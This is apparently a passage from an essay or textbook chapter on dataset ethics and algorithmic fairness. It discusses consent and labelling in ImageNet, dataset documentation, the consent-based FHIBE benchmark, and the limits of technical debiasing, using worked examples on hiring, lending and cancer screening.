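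The audit also covered the best-known part of ImageNet, the image collection used in the computer vision breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Only three of the 1,000 categories in that part are kinds of people, such as "scuba diver", but face-analysis software found between 101,070 and 132,201 people in the pictures, many of them in categories for objects. In categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", the researchers identified about 60 pornographic or voyeuristic images, including some taken up women's skirts. They could easily use a commercial face search engine to identify women in such categories, some of whom were teachers, medical professionals or professors.

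Even if a program learned to recognise miniskirts perfectly from these pictures, the women in them would be wronged just as much. This is the clearest support for the claim that handling data about people creates duties that don't depend on how well the program works.

Many dataset creators have relied on Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a photograph on certain terms. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy, because such a licence covers only copyright, and the photographer can't consent on behalf of the person in the picture. They cite a 2007 dispute between Virgin Mobile and a schoolgirl whose photograph had appeared on a billboard.

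Consent can't be an absolute requirement, though. ProPublica could hardly have asked thousands of defendants for permission before it examined their COMPAS scores, and a rule that forbade the investigation would have protected the court software more than the defendants. Consent can also be too weak a safeguard, because an applicant who has to tick a box before Frank will read her CV isn't really free to refuse. It makes more sense to treat consent as the normal requirement, and to expect anyone who goes without it to show that the purpose is important and that the people in the data won't be exposed.

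### Labels as judgements

Even a person who agreed to appear in a dataset could object to how it labels them. In the 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen looked at the "person" branch of the full ImageNet, which has over 14 million images. A child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Paid workers had sorted the images at an average rate of 50 a minute.

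Crawford and Paglen argue that such labels repeat the mistake of physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces. The mistake can enter through the overall scheme, a single category or the label on a particular picture. Better workers could have corrected the label on the sleeping woman, but they would still have been using a category that assumes snobs look alike.

The ImageNet team had meanwhile audited the same categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive in itself or could offend when applied to someone, such as a sexual orientation or a religion.

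| Person categories in ImageNet | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 2,832 |
| Flagged as unsafe | 1,593 |
| Remaining | 1,239 |
| Remaining and possible to recognise from a picture | 158 |

The team planned to remove the unsafe categories, which covered about 600,000 images, and recommended that developers train only on 158 of the "safe" ones. Most of the other safe categories were like "philanthropist", which nobody can identify from a photograph. By the team's count, fewer than 6 per cent of all the categories were suitable for teaching a computer to recognise people.

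In a statement quoted in The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan but doubted that this kind of "technical de-biasing" would go deep enough. They argue in their essay that there is no neutral standpoint for labelling people. That may be true, but some labels involve much more judgement than others. People with very different politics can agree on who is a scuba diver, because a diver has a tank and a mask, but they have no such test for "loser". The team's filter roughly follows this distinction, so it does more than tidy up the vocabulary. Still, Yang and colleagues say that even a "safe" label may be one that nobody ought to infer from a picture.

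The point applies to Frank's files too. Every entry in the label column is true if the heading is "hired by Frank", but renaming the column "suitable" makes the entries for the qualified women he turned down false. A model could then reproduce those false labels with perfect accuracy.

### Interests that groups share

Suppose Frank's firm asks past applicants for permission to use their files, and a graduate of the women's college agrees. Her file now helps determine the score of the next applicant from that college, who never agreed to anything. The second woman could not have prevented this by withholding her own data, because the model scores her based on other people's.

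The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen bases a theory of data governance on this relation between people. Companies want data about one person largely because they can use it to learn about similar people, so individual consent leaves out most of the people affected. Viljoen concludes that these people need a collective say. In work on relational ethics, Abeba Birhane argues that designers should start from the people a system is most likely to harm. Birhane and Prabhu argue similarly in their audit, and cite work on who gains power from a dataset as well as on whether a model's error rates match across groups.

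Unlike consent and labelling, this explains how a dataset of willing participants and accurate labels can still harm people outside it. It is less clear who should speak for a group. Amsterdam's Participation Council came close to what Viljoen has in mind, but the city went ahead with Smart Check against the council's advice. A council with a veto would have had more effect, but 15 people can't represent every applicant, and members of a group often disagree.

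A group may also have an interest in more data collection. The network that predicted knee pain from X-rays explained more of the racial gap in pain when its developers trained it on more diverse patients. If every Black patient had kept their X-rays private, each would have been within their rights, but Black patients as a group might have received worse care.

### When critics show the pictures

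Crawford and Paglen displayed faces from several datasets at an exhibition in Milan in 2019 and 2020. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accuses them of doing what they criticise. Lyons discloses a personal stake as one of the creators of JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use, but nobody asked them about an exhibition. Photographs that visitors and the press took of the display then spread online. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed a woman's face, and Lyons spent several days getting it taken down.

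Crawford said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could have their pictures removed. Lyons replies that consent is meaningless unless it is given beforehand.

Lyons's charge is fair. It relies on the idea that people who use data have duties, so it doesn't count against that idea. It shows that a good cause doesn't exempt anyone from those duties, at least when a less intrusive method would work. Crawford and Paglen had such a method, since they covered the faces in the ImageNet pictures that illustrate their essay.

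Lyons also corrects their description of JAFFE as a set for training machines to recognise emotions. He and his colleagues made it in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions, and later shared it with other scientists. Computer vision researchers turned it into a standard test for their programs. A dataset can easily stay in use after the purpose its subjects agreed to has ended, and later users may not know what that purpose was.

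### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet describing its operating limits and test results. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes similar documents for datasets. Its 57 questions cover a dataset's life, from why it was created to how it is maintained. If Frank's firm had 4,000 files, an honest datasheet might include these answers.

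| Stage | Some of the questions | The firm's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid for it? | The personnel office kept the files to run its hiring. Nobody planned to train a program. |
| Composition | What is each entry? Is there a label? Is anything missing? Does the dataset contain sensitive data? | Each entry is an applicant, and the label is whether Frank hired them. Job performance is missing for everyone he rejected. Some CVs mention illness. |
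| Collection | Did people know about the collection and consent to it? Can they change their minds? | Applicants sent their CVs to get a job. Nobody told them about the program, and they have no way to withdraw. |
| Preprocessing | What did the creators clean or remove? Did they save the original data? | The firm deleted the sex column but kept college and postal code. It still has the original CVs. |
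| Uses | What could lead to unfair treatment? What should nobody use the data for? | Frank hired 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women with equal qualifications. Nobody should use the label to predict who will do the job well. |
| Distribution | Will outsiders get a copy, and on what terms? | A software vendor has asked for one. Applicants never agreed to that. |
| Maintenance | Who is responsible? Will anyone correct errors? Is there a limit on how long to keep the data? | Nobody is responsible. The firm promised to delete files after two years, and some are nine years old. |

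The answers would give the firm several reasons not to build its screening program, all available before it trains a model. The questions about composition and collection are most useful before data collection begins, when the answers can still change the plan. For the same reason, creators are supposed to think while they fill in the form, so the proposal opposes automating the process.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over about two years, partly by watching product teams at two technology companies use them. They reworded questions that could be answered with just yes or no. They also dropped the separate section on law and ethics, because teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these came up at the relevant stage of the work.

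A datasheet's usefulness still depends on what its author knows and is willing to disclose. Nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and the paper acknowledges that writing a datasheet takes time that organisations may not reward. Documentation also helps only if people read it. German Credit came with a record of how it coded applicants' sex, but many fairness researchers evidently overlooked it.

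### Language data and archives

Text datasets need some documentation of their own, because a program that handles one group's language well may fail on another's. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* proposed a form for this documentation in 2018. Its fields include the reason for choosing the texts, the exact variety of language, the circumstances in which people spoke or wrote, and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class of both the speakers and the annotators. A full statement accompanies the dataset, and papers that use the data include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

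The fields on annotators would have been useful for the toxic-comment datasets. If a statement recorded that no annotator spoke African American English, a developer would have a reason to check how the filter treated that dialect. A developer could learn the same thing from an audit, but only after building the filter.

*A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) adds sections on limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance to the original data statement format. A data statement now includes much of the same information as a datasheet.

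Archivists have dealt with similar problems for much longer. Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru's *Lessons from Archives* (2020) recommends that dataset creators adopt some of their practices, such as writing a collection policy before gathering material, employing trained curators and letting communities help run collections about themselves.

Archives also restrict access to sensitive material, which could help with a problem with deletion that Crawford and Paglen raise. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. Copies had already spread, and models trained on them stayed in use, so the deletion removed the public evidence but did not stop the photographs from being used. A closed archive could have kept one copy for approved auditors. That would be a reasonable compromise for most pictures, but a poor one for voyeuristic pictures, because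 every extra viewer adds to the harm.

### Do engineers notice more with a datasheet?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes a July 2020 study in which 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while working on a troubling task. In the task, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. About 89 per cent showed people who appeared white, and 71 per cent showed men. Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen engineers a datasheet.

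Ten of the 11 engineers who had a datasheet read at least some of it, although three at first put it aside as too long. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Four of those seven first did so while reading the datasheet. All four engineers who suggested finding different data had a datasheet.

With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap of this size between the groups, in either direction, about one time in five. The datasheet also stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male website and that the people in them had not necessarily consented, so it pointed to two of the problems Boyd had planted. A vaguer datasheet might have helped less, and could even do harm by reassuring people. One engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that others had already discussed the concerns, but then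 read it critically.

In the interviews afterwards, Boyd asked the engineers about the plan and then directly about ethical or legal problems. All but one named a problem, and the exception had a datasheet but never read it. A manager who asked directly about such problems at the start of each project might get much of the benefit of a datasheet with less effort.

Engineers who noticed a problem with the photographs disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the American population, some wanted them to match the shop's customers, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one rejected the idea after realising that faces differ in more than colour.

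### A dataset made with consent

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at Sony AI, tried to follow all this advice at once in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*. Their dataset, FHIBE, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and is meant for testing models for bias, not for training them. The researchers compared it with 27 earlier datasets that people had used for fairness tests. Only four of these mentioned consent, and seven were no longer available because their creators had withdrawn them.

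Everyone in the pictures signed a consent form that explained the uses and risks. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible. The recruiting companies had to pay them at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment was 12 times that minimum. An image generator painted over bystanders and number plates, and people then checked every picture by hand.

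The dataset from Xiang and colleagues also addresses the conflict between people's privacy and an auditor's need to know their race and other sensitive attributes. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues had to rely on paid strangers to guess people's gender, age and skin colour. They decided not to publish the guesses, and planned a website that would use them to rebalance a category on request. Xiang and colleagues asked the people in their dataset directly. They collected pronouns instead of gender identity because pronouns are usually public already, and ancestry instead of race because racial categories vary between countries. They published only totals for disability, pregnancy, height and weight, not individual answers.

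This reduces the conflict but doesn't end it. More detailed data helps an auditor explain a gap, but it also makes individuals easier to identify. When the researchers grouped people by the combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. The terms of use forbid trying to identify anyone, but they protect people only from users who obey them.

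### What it revealed about existing models

In tests of eight common tasks, models tended to do best on people who were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, dark-skinned or of African ancestry. The pattern varied a lot between models. Detailed labels for things like hair, pose and lighting let the researchers look for causes.

| Task | Gap | Main factor they identified |
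|---|---|---|
| Finding a face in a picture | Less accurate for people who use "he" | Baldness, in one of the models |
| Checking whether two pictures show the same person | Less accurate for people who use "she" | More varied hairstyles |
| Marking the parts of a face | Less accurate for older people | Grey or white facial hair |

These explanations matter for developers' ethical duties as well as for the engineering. Developers who know only that a model does worse on women might collect many more photographs of women. Knowing about the hairstyles lets them work on that problem instead, without intruding on more people.

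The labels also helped researchers investigate why models found people with darker skin more reliably in FHIBE but people with lighter skin more reliably in FACET, an earlier dataset. For one widely used model, the skin-tone gap in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among pictures showing most of the body.

Two models that connect pictures with text had cruder biases. OpenAI's CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69 per cent of people who use "he" and 38 per cent of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It also tended to place people of African or Asian ancestry in rural settings. When asked for a person's occupation, BLIP-2 sometimes answered with stereotypes such as "drug dealer" or "prostitute". Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

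### Cost and scale

The researchers bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal services and a data platform. That is about $74 for each image they released, excluding the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone led them to discard 5,855 images.

At $10.75 an image, replacing the nearly 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet's person categories would cost about $12.7 million, and replacing the pictures of people in Tiny Images would cost about $195 million. A large technology company could afford either, but few universities could. Prabhu and Birhane foresaw this difficulty, and also worried that paid datasets would draw mainly on people who need the money. FHIBE gives some support to the second worry, since 71.5 per cent of its images come from lower-middle-income countries. Its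 coverage of those countries is also a strength, because most image datasets badly underrepresent them.

Developers of large language models couldn't get consent for most of the web text they use, whatever their budget, because nobody could find most of the writers. This is the best practical argument against requiring consent for all training data. Developers still have other duties, and they can filter out private material, honour removal requests and document their sources. For images, Prabhu and Birhane also suggest blurring faces, using synthetic pictures and having an ethics board review large collections in advance. How well these measures make up for missing consent depends on the data. They seem more adequate for a restaurant review than for a photograph of someone's body.

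Recruiters offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found matches online for 14. If the same rate held for those they didn't check, a few dozen people may be in FHIBE without their consent, although some of the matches could be people who had posted their own pictures.

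### Consented data can still be biased

FHIBE isn't a neutral sample of humanity either. About 45 per cent of its images come from Africa and 4 per cent from Europe. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) calls it "demographically balanced", but it isn't balanced by geography. Participants had to pass a short English test to make sure they could understand the consent form. This was a sensible protection, but it excluded most people who don't speak English. The images are also less varied than those from the web, and usually show people close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many models did better on them than on web images, so a model could do well on FHIBE and still fail when used on a crowded street.

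In Frank's case, consent would not fix the main problem. Even if every past applicant had agreed to the use of their file, the nearest-neighbour program would learn from the same decisions and still mark down applicants from the women's college.

Partial consent could add a new bias. Suppose equal numbers of men and women had applied, and 90 per cent of the men but only 60 per cent of the women consented, perhaps because women had less reason to trust the firm. Women would then make up 40 per cent of the data instead of half. The women who consented might also differ from those who refused. For example, they might have had better experiences with Frank. To check even the first effect, the firm would have to count refusals by sex, and so keep some information about people who had asked it not to use theirs.

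## What can technical debiasing not settle?

Suppose Frank's firm gets consent for every file and debiases its model until its error rates are equal for men and women. A rejected applicant could still object that recruiters ignore the model when it favours a woman, or that nobody should judge people by a prediction from their CV. The firm could respond to the first objection by measuring what its recruiters do, but it could not answer the second by changing the data or the model. Critics of technical debiasing have raised several such objections, and a better method would help with some much more than others.

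### The people around the model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of a whole system, such as a court or a hiring process, and not of the software inside it. Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. They describe five "traps" that this habit creates.

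| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on the output | Judges follow a risk score for some defendants and override it for others |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a different setting | A court adopts software designed around another court's concerns |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may not be |
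| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes people's behaviour and aims | Judges who see a score for dangerousness think less about rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must involve technology | A court never asks whether it needs a risk score |

A guarantee of fairness can fail in practice if it covers only the tool and not the people who use it, an error known as the framing trap. Suppose a risk tool satisfies statistical parity by recommending jail for 30 of every 100 defendants, whether Black or white. Judges reject that advice and release 10 of the 30 white defendants but only 2 of the 30 Black defendants. If they otherwise follow the tool, the court jails 28 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants.

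An auditor can detect this by applying the same measure to the judges' decisions. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend that developers include at least one human or institutional element in whatever they evaluate for fairness. Measurement is therefore still useful despite the framing trap, which is a good reason to change where we measure.

The formalism trap, which is treating fairness as something a formula can fully capture, is harder to avoid because two firings can look identical in the data and differ only in the reason for them. Definitions of fairness also change through court cases, legislation and protest, and a developer who writes one into code takes a side without any public process. But legislators and officials also have to choose definitions, and a programmer can change a formula faster than a parliament can change a statute. Opponents can also challenge the specific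 terms of a written formula, provided they can see it and have some way to force a change.

Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, similarly concludes that fairness measures and technical fixes are never enough on their own to detect or prevent discrimination. The conclusion is based on the research literature and interviews with 14 data professionals in or close to the public sector. Under Dutch law, when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a group, a court asks whether the aim is legitimate and whether the rule is a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to achieve it. A fairness measure can show how large the disadvantage is, but not whether the rule meets those requirements. The risk of discrimination also depends on what happens to the people an algorithm selects and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected in time.

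### Which people are comparable?

Before measuring a gap, an auditor has to decide whom to compare. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a summary by the Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, of research it commissioned from Weerts, gives the example of fraud checks on small businesses. To find out whether the checks disadvantage owners of a particular origin, the institute recommends comparing businesses in the same sector.

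Suppose every business is either a restaurant or a consultancy, and inspectors check 10 per cent of restaurants and 2 per cent of consultancies, regardless of who owns them. If 60 per cent of immigrant-owned businesses and 20 per cent of other businesses are restaurants, inspectors check 6.8 per cent of immigrant-owned businesses and 3.6 per cent of the others. The overall rate is almost twice as high for immigrant-owned businesses, but within each sector the rates are the same. Neither comparison shows whether the inspectors have a good reason to check restaurants five times as often as consultancies.

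A study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found the same pattern. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. Some researchers handle such cases with a causal diagram that has two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through choice of department. They count only the direct path as discrimination by the university. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a fairness criterion of the same name that also relies on a causal model.

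Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that these diagrams misrepresent what sex is.

1. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst has to assume that one arrow could change while the others, and the meaning of "sex", stayed the same.
2. But patterns such as more men than women applying to study maths are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society, and not merely effects of sex.
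3. In a world without those patterns, sex would mean something different. Treatment of women in that world therefore doesn't show whether admissions in the actual world are discriminatory.

They compare sex with religion. If every Catholic attended Saturday services at a synagogue instead of Sunday Mass, a causal diagram of this kind would imply that being Catholic still meant the same thing. They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would differ from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no worse than rejecting people for their earlobes.

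In reply to related criticism, Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind causal diagrams, has argued that analysts can reason about a change even if nobody could carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that some changes turn a thing into something else, just as water without one of its hydrogen atoms is no longer water. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that counterfactual approaches may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

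The objection is strong against ambitious questions, such as which college one of Frank's applicants would have attended if she had been born a boy. It is much weaker against an audit that changes only the name on a CV, because anyone can check whether Frank invites fewer women than men with the same CV. But somebody still has to decide whether marking a woman down for her college also counts as treating her worse as a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want analysts to map the practices that give a social category its meaning, so that people can argue about which decisions wrongly rely on those practices.

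### Levelling down

An organisation can satisfy its chosen fairness measure by serving one group worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" when the loss isn't necessary to help anyone else. Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict cancer in white and Black patients, and 50 people in each group will develop it. The model identifies 40 of the 50 white patients and 30 of the 50 Black patients. The hospital lowers the cut-off for Black patients, which identifies five more of them but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Lowering it further would produce too many false alarms. The hospital can still close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for white patients, but the model would then miss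 five more white patients who will develop cancer.

| | White patients found | Black patients found | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 points | 30 |
| Lower cut-off for Black patients | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 10 points | 25 |
| Higher cut-off for white patients as well | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0 | 30 |

The third version looks best if you compare only the gap, but it misses as many cancers as the original. The final change deprives five white patients of an early diagnosis without helping any Black patient. If the hospital used the scans it saved to examine more Black patients, the loss would at least serve a purpose, and the question would be how to share scarce scans.

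Levelling down is common because most methods are designed to equalise a rate while keeping overall accuracy high. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the methods change those predictions in both groups, and the equalised rate falls between the two original rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the better-served group did worse than before in both.

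In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology, Weerts says there are "a billion ways" to make a model select equal numbers of men and women. The one that reduces accuracy the least may have little to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers. According to College voor de Rechten van de Mens, such methods are often ineffective and can worsen discrimination, because they usually ignore what caused the difference.

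Making one group worse off is sometimes justified. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The measure was temporary, and many gay people saw it as support for their cause. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model that works well only for the majority, which would give its owner a commercial reason to improve it.

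For most other cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum for every group, though someone has to choose that minimum. If the hospital had to find at least 70 per cent of cancers in each group, the second version in the table would pass, and the hospital would have no reason to make the third. In their tests, a minimum selection rate raised the lower group's rate to match the higher group's without first reducing the higher rate. The researchers ran those tests on the same data they had used to fit the cut-offs, so the results show that the idea works in principle, but not how well it would work on new people.

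### Loans that lower credit scores

Selecting more people from a disadvantaged group can also harm it later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show this with a bank whose customers gain points on their credit score if they repay a loan and lose points if they default. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, suppose the averages are

bank's profit = $100 × p − $400 × (1 − p)

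change in credit score = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

Suppose a bank has 2,000 customers in one group and 200 in another, disadvantaged group. The bank breaks even on loans to people with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, while borrowers' credit scores stay the same on average when that chance is about 67 per cent.

| Chance of repaying | Profit per loan | Score change per loan | Larger group | Smaller group |
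|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$50 | +52.5 | 1,400 | 20 |
| 70% | −$50 | +7.5 | 600 | 90 |
| 30% | −$250 | −82.5 | 0 | 90 |

1. With no fairness rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90 per cent chance of repaying. They make up 70 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller one.
2. Under statistical parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. Turning away good customers in the larger group would cost more than making risky loans in the smaller one, so the bank lends to 70 per cent of both.
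3. In the smaller group, that means 140 loans, 30 of them to people with only a 30 per cent chance of repaying. About 21 of those 30 people default, and their losses outweigh the rest of the group's gains.
4. Under equal opportunity, the bank must instead accept the same share of the people who would repay. Its 1,400 loans to the larger group reach 1,260 of the 1,680 who would, or 75 per cent. It reaches the same share of the smaller group by lending to everyone with at least a 70 per cent chance.

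| Rule | Loans to smaller group | Average score change in smaller group | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | +5.3 | $71,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 110 | +8.6 | $66,500 |
| Statistical parity | 140 | −3.8 | $59,000 |

The rule that gives the smaller group the most loans is the only one that lowers that group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also lower a group's average, and that either rule can instead raise or preserve it, depending on the groups. A bank that only maximises profit cannot lower the average if it stops lending before loans start to harm borrowers, as this bank does. A lender that made money from defaults through high fees would not meet that condition.

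The result depends on the bank's predictions being right. If the riskiest 30 borrowers each had a 60 per cent chance of repaying, rather than the 30 per cent the bank predicted, statistical parity would raise the group's average by 6.4 points. Liu and colleagues find more generally that fairness rules do harm in fewer situations when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group. This matters because such underestimates are often why people want a fairness rule.

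The model predicts only one step ahead, and in it a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. A credit score is also only a rough measure of well-being, since someone may be glad of a loan that lowers their score. Still, the example shows why a bank should check how its borrowers fare instead of assuming that more loans help them.

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing loans directly for their effect on the disadvantaged group, while limiting how much profit the bank loses. In this example, the bank would lend to the same 110 people as under equal opportunity. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed a training method that lets the user set a limit on the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods that estimate delayed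 effects from later data and use the estimates to improve the next decisions. Technical methods can therefore partly solve the problem of delayed harm, but they need data on what happened to people afterwards, which could take years to collect for a mortgage.

### Whether to predict at all

Sometimes predicting a problem is the wrong way to address it. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a court date is partly a proxy for being poor. If defendants miss hearings because they can't afford the journey, a less biased model would more reliably identify who is too poor to travel, but the court could pay their fares instead of predicting their absence.

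Weerts raises a similar doubt about predicting fraud. According to Cursor, she thinks a careful algorithm is expensive to develop and run, and that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. She has some sympathy for Amnesty's call for a ban, but thinks such algorithms could work in some cases if people used them properly.

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, argues more broadly that deciding what counts as acceptable behaviour or ill health is political, and that turning the decision into a sorting task hides this. Birhane accepts that debiasing can be part of the remedy, but not all of it.

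The best argument for still using a model is that prevention rarely removes the need to choose between people. Some defendants would miss court even with a free ticket to get there, and a hospital with more nurses would still have too few places in its care programme. Building a model can also expose a bad goal, as when researchers found that hospital software was predicting cost instead of illness. But an organisation should still consider the alternatives first. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, if an algorithm selects too many people from a protected group without justification and nobody can find a solution, the organisation must not use it.

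### The case for using a model anyway

Not using a model also has consequences. If Frank wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 qualified women and a model would wrongly reject 12, then eight more women in every 100 miss an interview when Frank decides. Many criticisms of models, including the doubts about labels and goals, apply to Frank too.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that bias is easier to prove in a model than in a person. Someone who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. Reading a model's code won't reveal what the model will do, but an investigator can run it again with one detail about the applicant changed. The investigator can also examine the program that trained the model, including the training data and the outcome the model was built to predict. If the firm had built the model to imitate a particular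 manager's decisions, the records would show that.

An engineer can then correct the model in ways that would be difficult with a person. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose recommendation letters underrate pupils of one race. Suppose Black applicants with a letter rated 6 do as well at college as white applicants with a 7. A model given applicants' race can learn this from past students' grades and adjust for it. Without that information, it will go on underrating the Black applicants. College voor de Rechten van de Mens advises organisations to avoid direct discrimination by leaving protected characteristics out of their algorithms. Following that advice is legally safer but would rule out this correction.

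This defence depends on access, because a model is easier to inspect than Frank only for people who are allowed to inspect it. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store all the components of an algorithm, including the training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The ruling that lets Workday keep its bias tests private shows that outsiders can't yet count on this access.

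Models also create a risk that separate human decision-makers don't, because many firms can use the same one. Suppose a qualified woman has a 20 per cent chance of an interview at each of ten firms. If ten managers judge her independently, she has an 89 per cent chance of at least one interview. If all ten firms use the same model and it produces the same result for each, her chance is 20 per cent. Each firm's selection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of one firm would not reveal the difference.

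Even so, the defence is strong where an organisation already makes many similar decisions, records their outcomes and lets outsiders test the model. It is weaker where the only available label is a biased person's opinion, because inspecting the model would reveal the problem but would not provide a better label to predict.

### Which limits could a better method remove?

Some of these limits come from mathematics and some from missing data, while others concern who has the authority to choose a goal.

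| Limit | Source | What a better method could do |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ | Mathematics | Make the gaps smaller, but rarely remove them |
| A method closes a gap by serving one group worse | Mathematics | Avoid needless losses by setting a minimum for each group |
| People override the model or use it selectively | Data | Detect this by measuring their final decisions |
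| A decision does harm later | Data | Predict and limit the harm, given enough follow-up |
| Records contain too little about a group | Data | Very little until someone collects more |
| People disagree about which comparison or harm matters | Authority | Show what each choice would lead to |
| People disagree about whether to predict at all | Authority | Compare the model with other ways to reach the goal |

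One of the two mathematical limits is a theorem, which no method can get around. The other, levelling down, happens when developers require only equality and accuracy, so they can avoid much of it by changing those requirements. The limits of data mostly come from a lack of time and money, although privacy law can also restrict what an organisation may collect.

Even perfect data can't settle who should decide whether an algorithm discriminates. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens recommends that a team with at least a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the field make that assessment. This is better than leaving it to the data scientist, but the list doesn't include anyone the algorithm might select. Selbst and colleagues worry that researchers become "accidental kingmakers" when they listen mainly to groups they already know.

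A model can better inform such a choice. Kleinberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that algorithms quantify trade-offs people would otherwise leave vague. In the loan example, moving from no fairness rule to equal opportunity costs the bank $4,500 and raises the smaller group's average score by a further 3.4 points. The calculation doesn't determine whether the change is worth making, or whether the bank, its regulator or its customers should decide.
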